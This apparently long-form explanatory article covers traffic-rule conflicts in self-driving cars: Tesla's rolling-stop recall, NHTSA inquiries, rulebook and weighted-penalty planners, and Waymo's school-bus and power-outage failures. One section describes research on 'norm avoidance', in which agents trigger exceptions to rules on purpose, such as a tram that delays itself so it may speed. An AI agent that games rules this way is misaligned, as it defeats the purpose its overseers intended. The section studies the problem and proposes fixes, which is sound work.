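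The sixth condition for a rolling stop, sufficient visibility, depends on the software detecting when its view is poor. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA is examining whether Full Self-Driving does this reliably in glare, dust and similar conditions. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the agency moved that inquiry to a more advanced stage in March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla had removed the rolling stop long before then, but the concern applies to any exception that a car may use only when it can see well. If glare hides a pedestrian and the software fails to detect the glare, the car treats two of the seven conditions as met when neither is.

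Shared software also lets a company correct a bad driving habit faster than anyone could in 50,000 human drivers. Tesla could remove the rolling stop from the whole fleet with one update, and according to NHTSA it has also taken action on the problem at Joppa.

### What a full stop does for other people

Musk's defence concerns what the car can see. A full stop also helps the people around it, including those the car has missed.

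One benefit of a full stop is the extra time it gives to see other road users. In 3 seconds, a car at 30 mph covers 40 metres, and a child running at 3 metres a second covers 9. Someone hidden behind a parked van when the Tesla reaches the line may be in plain view by the time it would have set off after stopping. The person in the driver's seat also has longer to notice anything the software missed. The law doesn't require a 3-second wait, and a driver may stop for only an instant, but much of the extra time comes from slowing to zero and speeding up again.

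A full stop also gives a pedestrian more time. A car three metres away and rolling at 5.6 mph arrives in 1.2 seconds. From a standstill at the same distance, a car accelerating gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, takes 2 seconds, and the pedestrian can see it start to move.

A full stop also makes the car predictable. At an all-way stop, drivers generally go in the order they arrive, and they work out that order partly by watching who has stopped. A car creeping forward at 5 mph might be about to yield or about to go, so the other drivers have to guess. Pedestrians have much the same problem, because a slowing car looks like one about to stop.

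The software permitted a rolling stop when it detected nobody at the crossing, but it could have missed someone. This weakens a reply Musk could make, that an empty crossing has nobody in it to confuse. Some of the people the software missed would have seen the car, and a full stop gives them a chance to get out of the way that doesn't depend on the car's cameras. This is the best reason to require a full stop even from a car with very good sensors. The size of the benefit is unclear. In the recall report, Tesla concedes only that entering without a complete stop "may increase the risk of collision", and doesn't estimate the increase.

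### The inquiry into Full Self-Driving's traffic violations

The recall ended one violation that Tesla had chosen to allow. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into other violations that drivers had reported while Full Self-Driving was engaged. The inquiry covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. It began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths.

The reports mostly concern cars that entered intersections on a red light or moved into oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and hit other vehicles. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. A driver who sees the car waiting properly may not expect to have to intervene.

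NHTSA is looking closely at whether drivers have enough warning to prevent a violation. Tesla classes Full Self-Driving as partial automation, which leaves the driver responsible for obeying traffic law. Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the company says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, but regulators say many drivers in accidents reported no warning before the car behaved erratically.

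By December 2025, complaints to NHTSA had risen from 44 to 62. The agency's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) included violations at railway crossings in the alleged defect. It asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for the number of miles the cars had driven with the system engaged. Without that mileage, nobody can turn a count of incidents into an error rate like the one in the fleet calculation. The crash reports that manufacturers must file regularly don't contain it, as Senators Markey and Blumenthal complained in a letter to the agency that Markey's office (2026) published in June.

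Tesla took months to answer NHTSA's questions. In January 2026 the company told the agency that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could review about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). After several extensions, NHTSA set 17 April as the deadline for the last details about the crashes.

At the beginning of September 2026, the inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage, according to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina. A timeline of federal action that Digital Trends published after a crash on 13 October shows no closure, upgrade or recall in this case. NHTSA has to carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026). Tesla could still recall the software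 voluntarily, as it did with the rolling stop.

A petition has asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's driverless taxis for speeding in active school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the evidence is three videos and four incidents, none of them a crash, and that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the request.

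## Planners that rank rules or put a price on breaking them

Tesla's engineers decided in advance which rule the car could break and listed seven conditions for breaking it. Nobody can write such a list for every rule conflict a car may face. Some cars and robots instead have a planner, a program that compares whole plans by how badly each one breaks each rule.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used for driverless cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule is a function *r* that gives any possible course of events *x* a score *r*(*x*), which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations.

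The choice of score matters once the car has to break the rule. Suppose a speed rule gives 0 to a car that always stays below 45 km/h and 1 to any other car. A car that has to exceed the limit briefly then gains nothing by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, possibly multiplied by the size of the excess. For collisions with people, they score the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies, so the car still brakes when it can't avoid hitting someone. A rulebook never rules out a plan, because the car sometimes has to choose the least bad of several bad plans.

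### Three ways past a van

In an invented example, a van is unloading in the road and will leave in 60 seconds. It blocks part of the lane, and a cyclist has stopped beside it. A car behind them can wait. It can also cross the solid centre line for 3 seconds, while the oncoming lane is empty, to pass them with a wide gap. Or it can stay on its own side of the line and pass the cyclist with a gap of 0.5 metres, where the rule requires 1.5.

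| Plan | Gap too small by | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 m | 0 s | 60 s |
| **Cross the line** | 0 m | 3 s | 0 s |
| **Pass close** | 1 m | 0 s | 0 s |

Under strict ranking, the planner compares the plans on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break ties. If *k* is the highest-ranked rule on which plans *x* and *y* differ, then *x* is better when

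*r*ₖ(*x*) < *r*ₖ(*y*)

This is called a lexicographic order, because a dictionary also orders two words by the first letter that differs. Minimum-violation planning methods use the same order to search for the path that breaks a ranked set of rules the least. NuTonomy's cars used variations of these methods to choose their paths.

Suppose the planner ranks the gap rule first, the line rule second and delay third. Passing close breaks the gap rule and crossing the line breaks the line rule, so the car waits. It would wait even if the van needed an hour, because no amount of saved time outweighs even a moment over the line. If delay ranked above the line rule, the car would cross.

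A ranking only protects the cyclist if the gap rule ranks high enough. If delay ranks first, the line rule second and the gap rule last, the car passes close to the cyclist. Censi and colleagues tested a similar choice with a stationary vehicle in the lane. When clearance ranked above lane-keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary. When they swapped the two rules, the path stayed in the lane but passed closer to the vehicle than the clearance rule allowed. Waymo later swapped two of its own rules as well.

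A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other. Then *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule on which *x* scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* scores better. If delay ranks above both the gap rule and the line rule, and those two are unranked relative to each other, then crossing the line and passing close are both better than waiting, but neither is better than the other. Censi and colleagues like this because regulators can fix the important priorities and leave the details to manufacturers. In this example, though, it would leave the cyclist's safety to whoever programs the planner.

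### Weighted penalties

The alternative is to give each rule a weight, which works as a price per unit of violation, and choose the plan with the lowest total:

*J*(*x*) = *w*₁*r*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*r*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ(*x*)

In this example, each second of delay adds 1 penalty point and each second over the line adds 10. The table shows the totals for two different penalties per metre of missing gap.

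| Plan | Gap at 100 points per metre | Gap at 20 points per metre |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 60 | 60 |
| **Cross the line** | 30 | 30 |
| **Pass close** | 100 | 20 |

At 100 points per metre the car crosses the line, and at any price below 30 it passes close to the cyclist. A designer who misjudges a rare risk could easily arrive at a price of 20. Suppose the designer sets the price equal to the expected loss in seconds, and counts a collision with the cyclist as a loss of a million seconds. If passing this close hits the cyclist once in 10,000 times, the price should be 100. If the designer underestimates that risk by a factor of five, at once in 50,000 times, the price is 20 and the car chooses the dangerous plan.

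Even the higher penalty gives a bad result in some situations. If oncoming traffic keeps the car from crossing the line, it waits for a van that leaves within 100 seconds, but passes too close to the cyclist if the van needs two minutes. A strict ranking with the gap rule at the top would keep the car waiting.

### Weights within a rank

A planner can also combine the two methods. Censi and colleagues allow designers to merge two rules of equal rank into one, with the score *ar*₁(*x*) + *br*₂(*x*), where *a* and *b* are positive. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, give every rule both a priority and a weight. For each priority level *z*, the planner adds up the weighted violations of the rules at that level:

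*V*_z(*x*) = sum of *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ(*x*) over all rules *i* with priority *z*

A planner that ranks rules compares plans at the highest level first and goes down a level only if they tie, so no gain at a lower level can make up for a loss at a higher one.

In the van example, a designer could put the gap rule alone at the top and the other two rules together below it, with 10 penalty points for each second over the line and 1 for each second of delay. The car would then never pass close while another plan was available. Waiting would get 60 points and crossing the line would get 30, so the car would cross. If the van needed only 20 seconds, the car would wait.

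Kasenberg and colleagues describe a robot shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It can afford only one, but it could walk out without paying for the other. The rule against stealing has a higher priority than the rule to get what the person wants, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch. If both rules had the same priority and weight, stealing the watch and leaving it behind would each count as one violation, and the robot would have no reason to prefer either. The ranking also makes the decision easy to explain, because the robot can say that taking both items would have broken a more important rule.

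The driverless-car protocol by Cai and colleagues sorts its ten requirements into tiers and counts how many an action satisfies, starting with the highest tier. Counting makes weights unnecessary, but it ignores the size of a violation, so a gap ten centimetres too small counts as much as one a metre too small.

### Penalty points in an emergency

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) describes an agent for situations such as a rescue, where it may have to break rules to achieve something important. Each rule carries a penalty of 1 to 3 points, depending on how serious the violation is. The agent incurs the penalty at every step where it breaks the rule, so a car that speeds on four sections of road is penalized four times. Driving along a section takes 5 units of time at more than 55 mph, 10 units at 36 to 55 mph and 15 units at lower speeds. A stop takes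 2 units.

In non-emergency mode, the agent minimises penalty points first and time second. In emergency mode it does the reverse, so it would accept any number of ordinary penalty points to save one unit of time. The framework therefore uses weights to compare the rules with each other, but a strict ranking between the rules and time.

Tummala and Inclezan limit this with a hard constraint. They assign a special high penalty, such as 50 points, to breaking the rules about pedestrians and stopped school buses, and forbid any plan that breaks one of these rules. If every plan would harm someone, the operators can replace the ban with an instruction to minimise these violations before anything else.

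The traffic tests used a small simulated town with 14 locations. In one example, the emergency agent entered a "Do not enter" road and exceeded the speed limit on all four sections of its route. It took 30 units of time and collected 15 points. The non-emergency agent took a different route, stopped for a school bus, and arrived after 67 units with no points.

In another test, people were crossing the road halfway along the route. The emergency agent drove at 85 mph where the limit was 25, stopped for the pedestrians, and then drove at 45 mph where the limit was 15. An earlier planner by Harders and Inclezan did not stop for the pedestrians in its risky mode, which looked only for the plan with the fewest steps. Its plan would take 20 units on the new scale, compared with 17 for the emergency agent's plan, because the earlier planner drove the last section at only 15 mph.

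The agent chose 85 mph because of how the framework scores speed. Driving at 65 mph would have taken the same 5 units and incurred the same 3-point penalty, since the penalty stops rising at 20 mph over the limit, so the agent had no reason to choose the lower speed. The hard constraint doesn't prevent this, because it covers failing to stop for pedestrians but not approaching them at a speed that makes stopping difficult. A real car needs about 90 metres of hard braking to stop from 85 mph.

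The planner took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds to find a plan when it had six speeds to choose from, and 12.6 to 18.6 seconds when it had eleven. An improved version took at most 3.5 seconds with six speeds and 6 seconds with eleven, which is still too slow for a car that has to react to traffic. Tummala and Inclezan also suggest a use where speed matters less, in which policymakers could simulate people who try to minimise their penalties and look for weaknesses in a set of rules before adopting it.

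### Safe distance as a hard limit

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, took a different approach at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), treats safe distance as a limit that the planner may not trade for time or comfort. It formalises five rules:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car in front.
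2. Leave enough room when moving in front of another car.
3. "Right-of-way is given, not taken."
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For two cars in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

*D* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*₁) − *u*²/(2*b*₂)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *u* is the speed of the front car and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most *a* during that time, and then brakes by at least *b*₁. It assumes that the front car brakes by at most *b*₂. If both cars drive at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b*₁ = 4 and *b*₂ = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 26 metres.

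When the gap becomes smaller than *D*, the rear car has to start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that does this never hits the front car, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to confirm that the model prevents collisions along the direction of the lane.

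The model also avoids some conflicts that a rulebook would have to settle. A car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and obeys the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately didn't require a car to speed up when another approaches quickly from behind, because the first car might have to brake for one in front at the same moment.

Under the rule that right-of-way is given, a car with priority still has to check that the other car is yielding. If someone runs a red light, the car with the green light must avoid the collision if it can. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving together with permission to drive assertively, so a car may make others adjust to some extent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the rule that a car should change lanes only when nobody else has to adjust, because a car that followed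 it would block traffic in most places. Casimiro and colleagues' negotiating cars follow a rule close to that one when they ask to go first at an intersection.

A hard limit still involves a trade-off between safety and delay, but the designers make it when they set the parameters. If they assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance in the example would rise from 26 to 40 metres, and traffic could no longer flow normally. If they assumed too little braking, the guarantee would fail whenever the front car braked harder than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. Cai and colleagues point out that RSS doesn't guarantee that every car makes progress.

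### Who can justify the weights?

The main objection to weights is that nobody knows what they should be. Tummala and Inclezan say that their three-point scale is only an illustration, and that experts in ethics and traffic regulation would have to set the real penalties. Data may not be enough to set them either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it causes fewer than one fatality per billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Their argument is about the safety of a whole car, but a designer would face much the same problem in measuring how often a close pass kills a cyclist.

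One argument for weights is that they make trade-offs explicit, so other people can dispute them. A ranking also implies trade-offs, and some are extreme. A planner that ranks the gap rule above delay, for example, will accept any delay to avoid leaving a gap one centimetre too small.

However, ranking rules requires fewer judgements than pricing them. NuTonomy's cars had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimate that a complete rulebook for Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. The order of a dozen groups seems easier to debate publicly than 200 prices, although the planner still needs some way to trade off rules within a group. Censi and colleagues argue that regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public discussion.

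One of their experiments shows why this shouldn't be left to engineers. In a simulation, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres in front of a car, too close for it to stop. One was in the opposite lane and the other was driving the wrong way in the car's own lane. When the planner treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the planner gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle. This ranking keeps the car free of blame and protects the driver in the opposite lane, who has done nothing wrong, but it makes the impact harder, so people could reasonably disagree about it.

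### When strict ranking stops the car

Strict ranking can also keep a car from moving at all. The car behind the van waits indefinitely if the van never leaves and the line rule ranks above avoiding delay. Every trip carries some risk, so a planner that minimises expected harm before anything else will leave the car parked.

One reply is to ignore risks below a threshold. The gap rule already does this by scoring any gap above 1.5 metres as zero. Another is to rank being blocked as the worst violation, as Censi and colleagues do in their example of an obstacle in the lane. This works well when there is a safe way around, but if oncoming traffic prevents the car from crossing the line, the ranking makes it pass the cyclist without crossing. Tummala and Inclezan's suggestion of a maximum travel time has the same weakness unless the rules that protect people still rank above it.

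A planner can also allow a margin of tolerance, an option that Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, mentions for agents in uncertain environments. Let *m* be the best score that any plan achieves on the top rule. The planner keeps every plan with

*r*₁(*x*) ≤ *m* + *δ*

and then compares the remaining plans on the next rule. With a *δ* of 0.1 metres, a plan that leaves the cyclist 1.4 metres stays in the comparison even if another leaves 1.5. But somebody has to justify the size of *δ*, so this brings back part of the problem with weights.

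Priorities can also depend on the situation. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) models a car that has to decide whether to cross a solid line to let an emergency vehicle pass. The car has a separate set of preferences for each legal context and infers from its observations which context applies. This resembles real traffic law, which has many exceptions, but an agent that learns by trial and error could exploit them.

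### Agents that create their own exceptions

Alcaraz uses the term norm avoidance for cases where an agent follows the wording of a norm but defeats its purpose, for instance by deliberately triggering an exception. People did this during the COVID-19 lockdowns, when some adopted dogs partly because dog owners could go outside.

In one of the thesis's examples, a driverless tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It gets a higher reward for carrying more passengers, so it waits too long at a stop and then speeds to make up the time. It never breaks the rule, because it is always behind schedule when it speeds. Ranking "no violations" first therefore doesn't prevent this behaviour.

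Alcaraz's solution is to track who caused the exception. An agent is responsible for it if some other available action would have made the exception less likely. The basic version of the method uses this ranking:

1. Minimise violations.
2. Minimise actions that are permitted only because of an exception the agent caused.
3. Maximise reward.

The tram then leaves on time, because waiting would make it responsible for its own delay. Alcaraz compared this method with a plain reward-maximising agent in six small test cases. The reward-maximiser behaved correctly in one case and the basic method in four.

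The basic method failed when something else had caused the exception. For example, a car may drive on the pavement if an obstacle blocks the road, and the basic method let it do so even when it could have taken a longer legal route. Alcaraz therefore added two steps before reward: reach the goal, and then comply with the norm as far as possible even though an exception applies. This raised the score to five out of six.

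In the remaining case, an agent that manages energy may buy from the national grid only if it has consumed less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. It consumed less because it gave some energy to its neighbours, which also allowed it to buy more. Alcaraz considers the purchase legitimate because helping the neighbours was a goal in its own right. A version of the method that excuses such cases got all six right, though Alcaraz acknowledges that some people may prefer the stricter version. Alcaraz designed both the cases and the standard of correct behaviour, so this result is weak evidence of how the method would work elsewhere.

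The method also considers only one agent's responsibility at a time, and Alcaraz does not settle how to handle agents that create exceptions for each other. For instance, two trams on the same line could take turns delaying each other, so that each would be allowed to speed because it had not caused its own delay.

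## Waymo at school buses and at dark traffic lights

Ranking rules helps only if the right rule is at the top and the software can tell when that rule applies. Both conditions failed when driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, encountered stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026.

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* points out. The stop arm is a sign that folds out from the side of the bus. Children may be about to cross in front of the bus, where a passing driver can't see them until the last moment.

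On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and met a bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passing close to the children, and drove off along the other side past the stop arm. The car had no safety driver on board. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about the incident.

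### Making way for a bus that stood still

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the notice it filed on 10 December. The violations happened in four steps:

1. The car slowed down or stopped for the school bus.
2. The software predicted what the vehicles around it were going to do.
3. From these predictions it wrongly concluded that the car might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, such as a public bus.
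4. The car drove on to get out of the way, although the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

Earlier versions of Waymo's software also had features for making way for priority vehicles, but those features did not lead the cars to pass buses. They began to do so only after the release of 20 August 2025, which changed the prediction method and reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

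A violation therefore needed two mistakes at once, a wrong prediction and a wrong order of priority:

| | Car seems to be in the way | Car seems not to be in the way |
|---|---|---|
| **Making way ranks first** | drives past the bus | stays |
| **Staying stopped ranks first** | stays | stays |

Before the August release, the cars were apparently in the top right cell. Testing them at school buses would have found nothing wrong, because the order of the two rules didn't matter until the new predictions moved some encounters into the top left cell. If Waymo's engineers had written the priorities down as a list, somebody reading it might have noticed the problem earlier, but it isn't clear from the recall report whether they had.

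Waymo's fix put staying stopped first. This is safer than repairing only the predictions, because the car stays where it is even if a later release gets the predictions wrong again.

The new order does almost no harm when the vehicle that seems blocked is the school bus itself, since a bus with children boarding isn't about to leave. But it could do great harm when an ambulance is behind the car. Waymo had good reason to want its cars to make way. On 1 March 2026, one of them blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports. A human driver caught between a school bus and an ambulance might edge to the side of the road without passing the bus, but a rule to stay stopped doesn't allow this.

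Waymo had to correct its software again a few months later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could enter construction zones on freeways and drive through them at speed. The software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Censi and colleagues envisage a rulebook of about 200 rules, which would contain about 19,900 pairs of rules. Most of these pairs will never conflict, but engineers have to find the ones that can, and the school bus fix settled only one of them.

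### Twelve citations or twenty-five incidents

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, but no collisions.

The school districts counted more incidents. Austin's had documented 19 by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo. CBS News reported that Atlanta's schools knew of six by early December. In a letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the Austin district's lawyer wrote that one car passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

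Some of the difference may come from incidents that never led to a citation, such as the earliest case that Waymo traced to the fault. Some of the incidents may also have had other causes, in which case the recall repaired only one of several faults.

In the eight weeks from the first known case to the end of the repair, the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles and received about one citation for every 1.3 million miles. A car drives most of its miles nowhere near a stopped school bus, so a useful rate would divide the violations by the number of encounters with such buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle. Without it, nobody outside the company can check the statement by Mauricio Peña, Waymo's safety chief, that the update made the cars better than human drivers at this task. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports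 of vehicles not stopping* (2025) gives his full statement.

The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This would have been a form of regimentation, since a car that isn't on the road can't pass a bus. Waymo would also have lost more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

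One argument for refusing is that many of the passengers would otherwise have travelled in cars with human drivers, and Waymo says its cars have 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. But that figure covers all kinds of driving and may not hold at bus stops, where Waymo's cars had just developed a fault that human drivers don't have.

The fines were tiny by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that draws on Reuters, puts them at $300 each, or $6,000 for 20. Presumably the fines didn't affect whether any car passed a bus. Evidence of the violations probably had more effect. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses its cars had passed. On 1 December, after a 20th citation, the district published videos of the incidents, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's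 *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall the next day, although NHTSA had asked about one a week earlier.

### A correct stop and a wrong answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, almost two months after the repair, a school bus stopped to pick up students in Austin, on a road with two through lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, describes what happened next.

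Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the company's cars from a distance. A fourth car passed in the lane next to the Waymo. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it, and nobody crashed.

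So the Waymo and five other vehicles broke the law. This somewhat fits Peña's claim about human drivers, although a single bus stop can't establish a rate. The Waymo may also have kept the car behind it from passing until the Waymo moved off.

The new order of priorities couldn't prevent this violation. A rule to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals applies only if there is such a bus, and the assistant had just told the car that there wasn't. The car could in principle have ignored the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that assistants answer questions from the cars but don't monitor or steer the cars, and that the software can reject the advice.

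An invented calculation shows when it should. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 per cent, and assistants give the wrong answer once in 100 times, whichever answer is right. After one "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.01)/(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

or one in 12. Waiting for the bus costs perhaps 30 seconds. If wrongly passing it costs 10,000 seconds on average, the car should go only when the chance is below 0.003, so it should stay. A second "No" from another assistant would bring the chance down to about one in 1,100, and then the car could go. But the second answer adds very little if both assistants are misled by the same poor picture.

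*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on how seven companies use remote assistance, raises two possible explanations for the wrong answer. The assistant may have had no American driving licence, or the connection may have been slow. Neither seems likely. Waymo lets its assistants abroad work with a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. The typical one-way delay for assistants in the United States is about 0.15 seconds, which hardly matters when the question is about a stationary bus. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause. It is also investigating an incident two days later that involved a bus on a route for students with special needs.

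The public hears mostly about the assistants' failures, because when an assistant prevents a violation, there is usually no citation or investigation. All seven companies also refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants intervene. This case therefore doesn't show that the cars would do better without assistants.

### Most incidents came after the repair

In November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall of Waymo vehicles solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA opened it because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the repair, according to the agency's document, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency also wants to find out what caused the later incidents. It has not found that the fix failed.

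Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

How damning the regulator's statement is depends on how long the two periods were. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the repair was complete and 30 in the roughly 35 school weeks after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the repair, but the number per week would have fallen from 2.5 to about 0.9. Waymo's weekly mileage also rose from about two million in October 2025 to over four million in February 2026, so the rate per mile would have fallen even further.

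Waymo's reply makes this reassuring reading less certain. If there were no violations after March, all 30 of the later incidents happened within about 14 school weeks. That is just over two a week, hardly fewer than before the November 2025 fix. This would mean that the fix did little and that something Waymo changed later solved the problem. The actual total would help to decide between these readings, but NHTSA has kept it confidential at this stage, according to Bot Mutiny, whose author read the filing.

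A lack of citations doesn't prove a lack of violations either, since a citation usually requires a camera on the bus and a school district or police force that acts on the recording. The months since March also include the summer holidays. But in the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin were committing 1.5 of these violations a week, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, which would amount to about 30 over 20 school weeks. If the district was still recording and citing violations as before, Waymo's reply implies that the cars' behaviour has improved a lot.

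### San Francisco without traffic lights

The Waymo car in Austin passed the bus after a quick answer from a remote assistant. Three weeks earlier, in San Francisco, many Waymo cars had waited too long for an answer.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

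According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars follow the usual rule for dark traffic lights and treat them as four-way stops. Tesla's cars used to roll through four-way stops, whereas Waymo's sometimes took the extra precaution of requesting confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go.

Early in the power cut, the cars mostly crossed intersections without sending requests. By the evening, as more of them reached dark traffic lights, the requests had overloaded the system, according to a report on a city hearing by The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Each car waited in the road until it received an answer.

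Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the cars also made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to company data that city officials cited at the hearing. That is roughly one long stop for every four or five crossings, although some of the stops may not have been at dark signals. Some accounts describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but one car could have stopped several times.

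Other people bore much of the delay. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Somebody had to come and move just over 60 of the cars. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

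### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

Waymo's cars also share a pool of remote assistants. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). This is enough as long as few cars need help at the same moment. If more cars need help than the assistants can handle, the result is what computer scientists call overload.

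Overload can set in suddenly. Suppose the assistants can answer 70 requests a minute and normally receive 50. A small power cut that adds 15 a minute causes hardly any delay. A larger one that adds 40 brings the total to 90, so the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait nearly three minutes. This example is invented, but it is consistent with Waymo's statement that the confirmations had worked well in smaller outages.

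The requests also came all at once. On an ordinary day, one car might send a request about a fallen branch and another about a delivery van. When a third of a city loses power, every car in that area reaches dark traffic lights and may send the same request.

For a single car, asking was reasonable. A check at a single crossing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than *d*/*L*, the delay divided by the loss from a crash. Suppose the average loss is equivalent to a delay of 100,000 seconds. If the answer takes 20 seconds, the check only has to prevent one crash in 5,000 crossings. If it takes ten minutes, the check has to prevent one in 167. This calculation leaves out the delay to other road users, and with ten vehicles stuck behind the car, the total delay is 11 times as long.

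The check was probably also less useful than usual that evening. It can catch, for example, a signal that has failed on one side only, where traffic on the other road still has a green light and won't stop. This is much less likely when the whole district is without power. The cars apparently had no information about the outage, so they couldn't take into account that the check had become both slow and less useful.

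The order of the answers also matters. If a taxi at the front of a lane sends its request two minutes after the taxi behind it, and the assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, the rear taxi gets permission first but can't move. This may well have happened in San Francisco. According to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking others, and clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

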